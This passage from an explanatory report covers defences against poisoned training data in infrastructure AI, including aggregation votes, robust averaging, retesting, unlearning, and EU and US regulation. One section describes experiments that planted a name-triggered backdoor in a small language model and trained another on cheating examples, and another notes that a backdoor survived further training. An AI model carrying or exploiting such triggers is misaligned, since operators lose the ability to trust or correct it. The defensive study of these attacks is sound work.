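Some bad records will pass every filter and carry valid signatures, so operators also need models that a few bad records can't change much, and equipment that stays safe when a model is wrong.

### Limiting the pull of each record

With squared error, one false peak of 50 megawatts among ten moved a forecast from 100 to 95. Developers can instead use a robust loss, which caps the pull of distant records. A common one is the Huber loss:

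$$L(r)=\begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}r^2 & \text{if } |r|\le\delta\\[2pt] \delta\left(|r|-\tfrac{1}{2}\delta\right) & \text{if } |r|>\delta\end{cases}$$

Here r is the error on one record and δ (delta) is a limit that the developers choose. A record's pull on the forecast grows with its error up to δ and then stays constant. With δ set at 9 megawatts, the forecast settles at 99 megawatts, where the false peak's pull of 9 balances the nine true peaks' pull of 1 each. An attacker who lowered the false peak from 50 to 0 would not move the forecast any further.

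In trimming, which goes further, the developers train a model, discard the records with the largest errors, and train again. Discarding one peak would bring the forecast back to 100, but in a real archive the first record discarded might be a true peak from a heat wave.

Both methods rely on the model fitting bad records poorly. At the relabelled joint, trimming would remove the 20 correct labels, which the label check also wrongly flagged. It would also miss a successful backdoor, because the model fits the poisoned records almost perfectly.

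### A vote among 101 models

Developers can also limit how many models a record can affect. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into separate parts, trains one model on each, and takes the models' most common answer. A hash of each record determines which part it joins, so adding a record changes only one part.

Suppose a bridge authority trains 101 models this way, and 70 of them classify a photograph as "cracked" and 31 as "sound". Each added record can change at most one vote. If an attacker changes 19 votes, the result is 51 to 50 and the answer is still "cracked". With 20 it could become 50 to 51. The number of added records that the answer is certain to withstand is half the margin, rounded down:

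$$\left\lfloor\frac{70-31}{2}\right\rfloor=19$$

In practice, the attacker might need more than twenty records, because each of the twenty would have to reach a different model that had voted "cracked" and change its vote on its own. The proof assumes that every record succeeds, so it holds however the attacker designs them. It also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

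Altering an existing record counts as two changes because the record may move from one part to another, affecting both. The same vote is therefore certain to withstand only nine altered records. If the authority assigns photographs to parts without using their labels, changing a label affects only one part, and the vote is certain to withstand 19 changed labels.

The guarantee fails if the parts mix at any point in training. Some software rescales every image using averages from the whole training set, which lets one record influence all the models. Levine and Feizi found and corrected this flaw in code they had adapted. Starting all 101 models from the same pre-trained model is a bigger problem. If that model contains a backdoor, a single trigger could change every vote.

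The proof also shows only that the answer won't change, which doesn't help if the answer was wrong to begin with. It would not have protected the relabelled joint, where the attacker changed 80 labels.

A demand forecaster produces a number, so its operator would take the median of the models' forecasts instead of a vote. With 101 models, an attacker who controls 50 of them can't push the median outside the range of the other 51.

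### What splitting the data costs

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the records, which can make the vote much less accurate. Levine and Feizi measured the drop in accuracy on three sets of images. The last column shows how many training images could be added or removed with a guarantee that the answers for at least half of the test images would stay the same.

| Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Changes withstood |
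|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 photographs of animals and vehicles | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

With 100 models, each had only about 390 pictures to learn 43 kinds of traffic sign, or about nine pictures per sign. The models made so many mistakes that the votes became closer, which also weakened the guarantee. An authority with only 100 photographs of cracks at a joint would face the same problem.

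This approach loses much less accuracy if the pictures are reliable and only the labels are in doubt. Each model can then learn general visual features from every picture, while using labels only from its own part of the data. In this way, 400 models classified 95.8% of the traffic signs correctly, and at least half of the answers were certain to withstand 176 false labels. The method would suit an archive of signed photographs with doubtful grades.

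Newer methods need fewer models. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many false labels it would take to change each model's answer, rather than assuming that one is enough. On the animal and vehicle photographs, ten models withstood up to 26.5% more false labels than 1,000 did under the older calculation. The main results are for infinitely wide neural networks, a mathematical idealisation, so an operator can't count on the same figures for a real network.

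Aggregation defences need a manageable amount of computing for inspection work. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model narrower as the number of models grew. Training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15. That delay hardly matters for bridge photographs, but it may matter for equipment that has to respond at once. Losada and colleagues warn that such defences would struggle to meet the time limits of mobile networks.

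A vote can also stop attacks much larger than its guarantee covers. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) tested an attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data used to train a small language model. Replacing the single model with a vote among 20 models cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 1.5% in one test, and to below 3% in all six tests.

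### Splitting by contractor or by month

A guarantee against 19 bad records does not cover a contractor who uploads 2,000 bad photographs. Dividing the archive record by record would spread those photographs across all 101 models. If the archive is divided by contractor instead, each bad contractor can change only one model's vote.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applies this idea to federated learning, where one participant can falsify any number of its own records. It assigns each participant to a group by user ID and trains a model for each group. In one test, 1,000 participants, 100 of them malicious, held images of digits and were split into 500 groups. The models' vote was certain to be right on 81% of the test images, whatever the attackers did.

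A bridge authority has far fewer contractors. With 15, a vote of 12 to 3 would withstand four bad ones. Splitting the data by contractor could reduce accuracy more than splitting it randomly, because contractors work in different conditions. If only two of the 15 work on the coast, the other 13 models may have been trained without any examples of salt corrosion, and they would outvote the two that were trained with them. A firm that registers under three names could also get three votes, and a labelling company that serves ten contractors could corrupt ten votes.

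An operator that collects data continuously could divide it by date, train a new model on each period's data, and take a vote among the latest models, as *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) proposes. Suppose a water company trains one model on each month's readings, and the latest 25 models vote 20 to 5. An attack that lasted seven months could change at most seven votes, making the result 13 to 12, so the answer would stand even if every reading in those months was false.

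This forces a patient attacker to keep up the attack for at least eight months. However, the method depends on reliable dates, because an intruder who can rewrite old readings in the historian could affect all 25 models in one night. The older models will also be out of date if the plant has changed. The researchers tested the method on news headlines, not sensor readings.

### Robust averaging in federated learning

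In ordinary federated learning, the server averages the participants' updates, so a few extreme ones can dominate. Suppose ten towns train a road-damage model together. For one parameter, seven send a change of +1 and three send −5. The average is −0.8, which moves the parameter the wrong way. The median is +1, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the three highest and three lowest values.

Cao and colleagues describe two other rules. Krum picks the single update closest to its neighbours. In FLTrust, the server calculates its own update from a small clean dataset and uses that update to evaluate the others. None of these rules guarantees that a particular answer will stay the same, and attackers can still do substantial damage with carefully crafted updates. For example, the three towns could send +0.5, which might pass for ordinary variation and still slow the model's learning.

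Unusual updates can also come from honest participants. If one town has the only gravel roads, its update may look like an outlier, and trimming it would leave the model worse on gravel. Robust averaging also needs an honest majority in each round, which the random draw of eight vehicles in the road-condition experiments didn't always provide.

### Outnumbering bad records with good ones

The NSA advises developers to add clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that they lose their influence on the model, provided there are only a few. One suggested method is data augmentation, or making slightly altered copies of existing records. Copying the whole archive would also copy the bad records and leave their proportion unchanged, so developers would have to copy only records they had verified.

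Adding clean data helps when it contradicts the false records, as extra correct labels would at the relabelled joint. But it can also create a backdoor if the poisoned records share a mark that similar clean records lack, as in the patched-digit experiment by Clarke and colleagues.

In their main experiment, they told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists written for other users without the instruction to the training data, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions from "Michael" in German, and none from anyone else. Training for just as long on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

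As with the digits, the clean examples left the trigger, here the name, as the only explanation. But when the researchers replaced the clean lists with less similar data, in this case general questions and answers, the German disappeared. In another experiment, they trained a model on examples of cheating on tests, under a prompt that asked for cheating. Adding honest answers to similar tasks raised the rate of harmful replies under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. When they added maths problems instead, the rate was 6.0%.

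An inspection archive could reproduce these conditions by accident. Suppose one contractor puts a logo in the corner of its photographs and labels every crack "sound". Adding other firms' correctly labelled photographs of the same joints would teach the model to report these cracks only when the logo is absent. The overall error rate would fall, but the model would still miss cracks in that contractor's photographs.

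Removing the mark should work better than adding more data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from every example, the German disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest standardising templates and tags before mixing data from different sources, though they haven't tested this as a defence. A bridge authority could crop logos and date stamps out of its images, but it would have to notice a trigger before it could remove it.

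These results also suggest that training on a suspicious batch alone is an unreliable way to test it, since the batch may do harm only when mixed with good data. The experiments used two small language models and a small digit classifier, so how often this happens with sensor or inspection data is unknown.

### Testing and releasing a retrained model

Operators need to test each retrained model on the trusted set and report the results separately for each type of asset. Suppose the set has 2,000 photographs, including 40 of cracks at one type of joint. The old model makes 40 mistakes scattered across the set, so its overall accuracy is 98.0%. The new model misses 36 of the 40 cracks and gets everything else right, so its overall accuracy rises to 98.2%, and only the separate results show that it is dangerous.

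Small groups of test examples leave a lot of uncertainty. A model that catches all 20 cracks of some type could still have a true miss rate of about 14%. A model could also pass every test and still contain a backdoor if the trusted set doesn't include the trigger.

CISA advises operators to test first on equipment built for testing, then on more realistic systems that are still separate from the working plant, and finally in production. In production, the operator can run the new model beside the old one for a few weeks, recording its answers without acting on them. For example, if the models disagree on 120 photographs and 90 of those show the same type of joint, an engineer should visit some of those joints before the new model's release. If the models agree, both may still be wrong, because they may have learned from the same bad records.

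If operators compare each model only with the one before it, an attacker could avoid detection by changing the model gradually. Suppose a level detector must stay within 1 centimetre of the previous version's answers, and false readings shift its answers by half a centimetre a month. It would pass every check and be off by 12 centimetres after two years. Operators should therefore also compare each new model with a fixed older version.

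An operator that keeps earlier versions of a model can switch back quickly. The operator also needs to keep each version's settings, alarm thresholds and data-preparation software, because an old model may fail with new ones. Switching back helps only if a saved version predates the bad records, and that version may not have been trained on data from pumps installed since.

### Telling drift from an attack

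When a deployed model's inputs or errors change, the operator has to work out why. NSA's rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attack. This assumes that attackers want quick results, but an attacker who knows the rule can poison the data gradually, as in the experiments on water-plant detectors.

Sudden changes often have causes other than an attack, too. If a utility sees 50 sudden changes a year and one is an attack, an alarm that treats them all as attacks will be wrong 98% of the time. The alarm may still be worthwhile, since most of the other 49 changes also need fixing. The greater danger is that an attacker will change the data gradually so that staff dismiss the change as drift and retrain the model on it.

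Operators do better to check first whether the readings are true. If household heat pumps are raising evening demand, separate meters at the substations should show the rise too. If a tank's recorded level has fallen slowly but a dipstick shows no change, the readings are false, and the operator should keep them out of training whether the cause is a worn sensor or an intruder.

Access logs and backups can help operators tell whether bad data was deliberate or accidental. An edit to last year's readings with no work order to explain it is much more suspicious than a slow change at every site with the same brand of sensor. CISA's example of monitoring for a maintenance model uses an algorithm to look for outliers in predicted downtime. The monitoring would also need a fixed baseline for comparison, because a slow enough shift never produces an outlier.

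### Removing bad data from a trained model

Deleting a bad record from the archive doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. For a simple average, the correction is easy. If ten peaks average 95 and one of them is a false 50, the average of the others is

$$\frac{10\times 95-50}{9}=100$$

There is no formula for removing a bad record's effect from a neural network, because each record also affected how the network learned from later ones. The reliable remedy is to retrain without the bad records, starting from a version that was not trained on them. If the operator uses a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data, it needs to retrain only the models whose parts contained bad records.

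Approximate unlearning is a faster alternative that adjusts the finished model to cancel the estimated effect of the bad records. The estimate may be wrong, so the adjusted model needs the same tests as any new release. Further training on clean data is not a safe substitute, because the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in language models survived it.

Removing only some of the bad records may achieve nothing. At the relabelled joint, with 80 false labels and 20 true ones, the operator would have to delete 61 false labels before the true ones were in the majority. Correcting 31 labels would be enough, because each correction removes a false label and adds a true one, but someone would have to look at those 31 joints, or at least their photographs.

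### Safeguards outside the model

Operators can install some protections that don't depend on the model. For example, a float switch can cut off a pump when a tank is full, whatever the model recommends. The switch must have its own sensor, because a false reading from a shared one would affect both. Such devices prevent the most dangerous outcomes, but a poisoned model could still waste money by running the pump when electricity is most expensive.

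CISA advises operators to set thresholds at which a system goes back to conventional automation or manual control. A pump controller might switch back whenever the model outputs a flow setting outside a fixed range, or when two level sensors disagree. A poisoned model whose settings stay within the range would not trigger the switch, so the range should be as narrow as normal operation allows.

How much these safeguards help depends on what the model does. Bad advice from a model that ranks pumps for maintenance takes weeks or months to cause a failure, but a model that opens valves can cause damage in minutes. CISA warns that problems with such systems can escalate before operators notice.

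| Safeguard | Model that ranks pumps for maintenance | Model that opens valves |
|---|---|---|
| Independent safety system | Can stop a vibrating pump before it breaks apart, but the pump is still out of service | Can prevent an overflow or a burst pipe |
| Fallback | Crews return to fixed inspection intervals | A conventional controller or an operator takes over |
| Human approval | Catches unnecessary repairs more easily than missing ones | Suits slow changes, but may be too late for fast ones |
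| Field checks | Can find a failing pump that the model ranked low | Can expose a false sensor, perhaps after the damage |

The maintenance model's worst error is leaving a failing pump off the inspection list. Suppose a company has 500 pumps and each month inspects the 50 that the model ranks highest. A supervisor who approves the list sees 50 reasonable choices and can't tell from it that the pump ranked 400th is failing.

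The company could use five of the 50 visits for pumps chosen at random from the other 450. If the model had wrongly ranked 40 failing pumps low, the crews would almost certainly find at least one of them within a year. If it had wrongly ranked only one low, they would have about a 12% chance of visiting it in that time. Requiring an inspection of every pump at least every two years would protect that single pump better.

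### How overreliance weakens human approval

Human approval stops bad recommendations only when people review them carefully. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may overlook safety information the AI misses, and may lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Frequent false alarms make this worse by distracting them. An engineer who has approved 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one. If that engineer carefully checks one recommendation in ten and approves the rest without review, approval will stop only about a tenth of the bad ones.

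Even a careful engineer may be looking at the same false records as the model. CISA recommends training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration or temperature sensor, or their own senses. It also suggests asking for explanations of the model's decisions, but says it is unclear whether current explanation tools are good enough for operational technology. These explanations may not expose bad data, because they can follow logically from a false reading.

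Operators can measure how well approval works by adding known errors to the queue and blocking anyone from carrying them out. If engineers catch six of 20, the operator shouldn't count on approval to stop more than about a third of similar mistakes. Engineers could also record their own judgement on some cases before seeing the model's. Regular practice at running the plant without AI would keep the manual fallback usable.

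## What do laws, standards and contracts require?

As of December 2026, most official documents on poisoned training data are voluntary. The main exception is the European Union's AI Act, but its training-data rules for infrastructure will not apply until December 2027. Older laws already bind power, water and transport operators, but they cover disrupted services and computer security, not what a model has learned. Operators can fill some of the gaps through contracts.

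### Which infrastructure models the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or critical digital infrastructure, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) narrowed the EU's definition of a safety component in July 2026. The term now means a component intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for convenience, efficiency or better performance does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

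The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows how the Commission would apply the category.

| What the model does | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts traffic lights to the traffic | Yes | It directly affects road safety |
| Detects heavy loads on weak bridges | Yes | It helps prevent a collapse |
| Senses pressure in drinking-water pipes | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
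| Forecasts electricity demand | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
| Predicts maintenance needs on roads or gas pipelines | No | Other safeguards work without it |
| Forecasts imbalances on the power grid | No | It has no direct link to harm |

On this reading, the high-risk rules would usually not cover a poisoned demand forecaster or pump-maintenance model. The examples do not include a model that grades cracks in bridges. Such a model resembles the maintenance models, but it would be high-risk if an authority relied on it to decide whether to close a bridge, because its failure could endanger people.

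Some of the Commission's distinctions are hard to defend. It counts a real-time translation tool for drivers and their control centre as high-risk, but not the imbalance forecaster, even though it accepts that the forecaster's errors could affect the stability of the grid. Software that looks for anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about matters such as shutdowns, but not if staff use its output to improve future operations. The same detector, trained on the same records, could be classified either way. Because the provider determines the system's intended purpose, it has a reason to describe its product as an aid to planning.

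These examples could still change. The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 and has said it will adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Regulators will probably use the guidelines as a starting point, although the guidelines are not law.

### What the Act requires of training data

Most duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A water company is the provider if it trains its own fault detector, but usually not if it buys one.

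The official text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to train and test a system on data that suits its purpose and represents its conditions well enough. The data must also be, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete". The Commission's summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound absolute, but only the full text is binding. The full text sets no maximum error rate, so it is unclear how a regulator would judge a model trained on bridge ratings like those in the US study, at least 48% of which were wrong.

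Providers must also have suitable practices for checking where data came from and for labelling and cleaning it. The data must suit the place where the system will be used, which could rule out using a bridge model on the coast if it was trained only on inland bridges. *Recital 67*, part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, confirms that the data-quality duty extends to labels. These duties apply regardless of motive, so a wrong "sound" label counts as an error whether it was accidental or malicious.

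The Act deals with attacks separately. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers, "where appropriate", to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". It also covers tampering with pre-trained components (model poisoning).

Article 15 is less clear about insiders. Its general cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", and an inspector who files false grades through a valid login may not be one. The sentence on data poisoning does not repeat that limit, so a regulator could read it as covering the inspector. Either way, Article 10 covers the false grades, and another part of Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

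That part also covers feedback loops in systems that keep learning after release. For example, if crews inspect only the pumps that a model ranks as risky, its next training set will contain few failures from the other pumps. The provider must reduce the risk that such biased outputs distort later training.

A provider can meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on digital products, where the two sets of requirements overlap. It must still meet the AI Act's data-quality rules. Infrastructure providers will assess their own compliance, because the AI Act currently involves outside assessors for only one category on its list of high-risk uses, biometric systems.

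### When the duties apply

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the infrastructure uses described above, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

Systems in service before the December 2027 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a vendor that sells one leak detector in November 2027 could still sell identical ones in 2029. The amendment does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change. If retraining does not count, a vendor could retrain an exempt system on years of bad records without the rules ever applying to it.

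Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if nobody changes them. A city's own water department would have to meet that deadline, but a private water company using the same software might not.

### Binding rules for power, water and rail

*EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*, by the Bavarian innovation agency Bayern Innovativ, points out that network operators must still comply with EU laws on cybersecurity and the resilience of critical services, as well as energy law and technical safety rules.

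The EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, covers energy, transport, drinking water and waste water. It requires operators to manage risks to their computer systems, including risks from suppliers, and to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. Operators could have to send this warning if an intruder altered a historian, the database that stores a plant's sensor readings. In January 2026 the European Commission (2026) proposed amendments to simplify the law.

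The Critical Entities Resilience Directive defines an incident as an event that "has the potential to significantly disrupt, or that disrupts" an essential service, according to a copy published by the law firm Osborne Clarke. A blackout therefore counts whether a clerk's mistake or sabotage caused it. The words "has the potential" might also cover a poisoned model that engineers caught in time, if it could have caused a serious disruption. The directive applies only to operators that each country designates as critical.

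Rail is not on the AI Act's list of critical infrastructure. The Act leaves AI in rail equipment mostly to the EU's rail laws, which should add matching requirements "in due course", according to the European Parliament and Council. Until then, the Act's Article 10 does not directly govern the data used to train these systems.

In North America, mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid require utilities to plan for supplier risks to their more important control systems. The plans must cover how vendors will report incidents and disclose known vulnerabilities, and how the utility will verify software. These rules could help a utility catch a tampered model update, but they would do little to catch a genuine update trained on false demand data.

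### Official guidance and voluntary standards

Two joint government documents give infrastructure operators the most direct advice. One, the NSA sheet of May 2025, comes from six agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including defence contractors, US federal agencies and infrastructure operators. It recommends practices but creates no legal duties.

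Nine agencies in seven countries issued the CISA principles of December 2025 for infrastructure owners and operators. The disclaimer reads, "All actions taken under this document are voluntary", and the principles do not override existing law. CISA warns that current international AI standards mostly suit office computing, so an operator that follows one may still have to work out how to apply it to a pump or a signal.

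NIST does not regulate utilities, so its work on AI in critical infrastructure is guidance. Its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning is a reference work, and its AI Risk Management Framework, which CISA recommends, is voluntary.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is more specific about poisoning. It says developers may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It tells them to document where public training data came from, and to treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. The European standards body ETSI based a technical specification, TS 104 223, on the code and then developed the specification into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard are voluntary. A company is legally presumed to comply with the AI Act only if it follows standards that the EU has listed for that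 purpose in its Official Journal.

Japan also relies largely on guidance. It issued a guideline on technical measures for AI security in March 2026, and its infrastructure ministry plans to define which data AI may learn from. That definition could keep confidential or unauthorised records out of training sets, but it would not show whether the permitted records are accurate.

Voluntary guidance can still have legal effects. A court deciding whether a utility was careless might consider the official guidance available at the time. A buyer can also make guidance binding on a supplier by writing it into a contract.

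### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Honest errors as well as attacks? | Provenance? | Tests after retraining? | Reporting of poisoning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes | Providers must have practices covering the origin of data | A new assessment after a substantial modification | Only if it leads to a serious incident |
| NIS2 | Yes, if they compromise data or services | No specific rule for training data | No specific rule | Only if it causes a significant incident |
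| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Yes, if they could seriously disrupt a service | No specific rule | No specific rule | Only if it causes or could cause a serious disruption |
| NSA sheet | Yes | Recommends signed records of every change | Recommends checks whenever new data enters | Creates no duty |
| CISA principles | Yes | Recommend controlling access to data and asking vendors about their supply chains | Recommend regular validation | Encourage voluntary sharing |
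| UK code | Mainly attacks | Tells developers to document public sources | Tells developers to retest after major updates | Creates no legal duty |

The binding rules are weakest on retraining and reporting. Under the AI Act, planned changes that a provider describes in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. A vendor that declares monthly retraining in advance may therefore not need a new assessment each month, though it must still keep the system accurate and robust throughout its life. The NSA's advice is much stricter, calling for the model to be verified every time new data or user feedback enters it.

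None of these regimes requires an operator to report poisoning simply because it happened. The AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If a utility finds 200 planted records and deletes them before training, the Act would not require anyone to report it. Other utilities that bought data from the same source might never hear about the planted records.

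### What an operator can put in a contract

A contract can require a vendor to give notice much earlier than the law does. CISA advises operators to have vendors disclose any indication that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This threshold is useful because it requires neither an accident nor proof of an attack. The contract should also set a deadline and list the information required, such as the affected model versions and datasets. A clause that only requires "prompt notice of material defects" lets the vendor decide what counts as prompt and material.

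Before buying a system, the operator should ask the vendor where the training data came from. If the vendor will not name a dataset for commercial reasons, it could provide the dataset's hash and promise to keep a copy for an investigator. The contract should also name any earlier models the product was built on. The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, to publish a summary of their training content. The summary helps a buyer see what kinds of sources the developer used, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents.

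From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The duty covers suppliers of models, tools and services, which probably includes labelling firms, and a breach can lead to a fine. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

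A buyer that plans to put a product to a new use should read the terms especially carefully. A city that buys an image classifier meant for cataloguing photographs and uses it to detect overloaded lorries on a weak bridge may become the provider of a high-risk system. The original vendor would then have to share its documentation and known failure modes, and give the city access for testing, unless it had clearly stated that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

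CISA's main concern with vendors' use of operational data is confidentiality, and it suggests a policy on where the vendor stores the data, how it is transmitted and whether the vendor may train on it. The operator should also ask whether the vendor will train the operator's model on other customers' data, because bad records in that data could affect the model through an update.

CISA recommends that the operator, not the vendor, control when AI features are on or off. This control is of little use if the equipment stops working without those features, so the buyer should test the equipment with them off before accepting delivery. The contract should keep the warranty and technical support in force when AI is switched off. It should also let the operator refuse a new model version and keep the old one, since an automatic update could install a model the operator hasn't tested.

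The operator also needs a contractual right to audit the vendor. CISA recommends audit provisions in cloud contracts, along with clear duties for data protection and incident response. An audit of a model vendor should cover its training records and the results of its checks, as well as its general security policies. Vendors may object that the records belong to other customers. A reasonable compromise could be to have an independent auditor examine the records and report only the findings.

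A large utility can bargain for all of this, but a town of 8,000 people may have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Several towns buying together would have more influence, though they would also share the same model and any faults in it.

### Who pays for a contractor's false records

Neither the AI Act nor the joint guidance specifies who must pay if a contractor's false records corrupt a city's model. In most places, that will depend on the contract and on ordinary negligence and fraud law.

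Suppose an inspection firm invents grades for bridges it never visited, and a city trains a model on those grades. The model misses a crack, and the city has to close a bridge for emergency repairs. The firm has broken its contract, so the city should be able to recover the fees it paid or the cost of new inspections. The cost of retraining the model and repairing the bridge is harder to recover.

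One obstacle is foreseeability. In English law and systems derived from it, a party that breaks a contract generally pays only for losses that both sides could reasonably have had in mind when they agreed to it. An inspection firm that signed in 2015 might say it did not expect anyone to train a model on its reports. That defence would be much weaker if the contract stated that the reports would be used for training.

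The city would also have to show that the false records caused the model's mistake. It could retrain the model and see whether the mistake disappears, but the result may depend on whether it deletes the false records or corrects them. Suppose the relabelled joint has 100 records, and two contractors each supplied 40 of the 80 false labels. If the city deletes one contractor's 40 records, only 20 of the remaining 60 labels are correct. The model's estimate rises only to 33%, still below the 50% alarm threshold, and it misses the cracks again. Each contractor could then argue that its records made no difference. If the city corrects those 40 labels instead, 60 of the 100 are correct and the model catches the cracks.

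Correcting the labels is a fairer test than removing them, because a contractor that had done its job would have supplied true labels. But someone has to find out what the true labels were, perhaps years later, so the city needs to keep the original photographs and the exact version of the training data.

Even a successful claim may not cover the loss. Many contracts limit a supplier's liability to a fixed sum or a multiple of its fee, and a small inspection firm may have little money or insurance. Courts in many countries will not let a company use such a limit to avoid liability for its own fraud, so the city could recover far more by proving that the firm invented the grades than by proving only that they were wrong. The firm might argue that the city was also careless, for example by never checking a sample of the grades before training.

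An injured driver would have a separate claim, probably against the city or whoever maintained the bridge. The outcome would vary by country, partly because some public bodies have legal immunity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and lets an injured person claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The person must still show that the software was defective and caused the injury. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

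The directive will not help the city recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim under it. The European Commission proposed a separate law to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. A city's main way to settle who pays is still the contract it signs before the first inspection.
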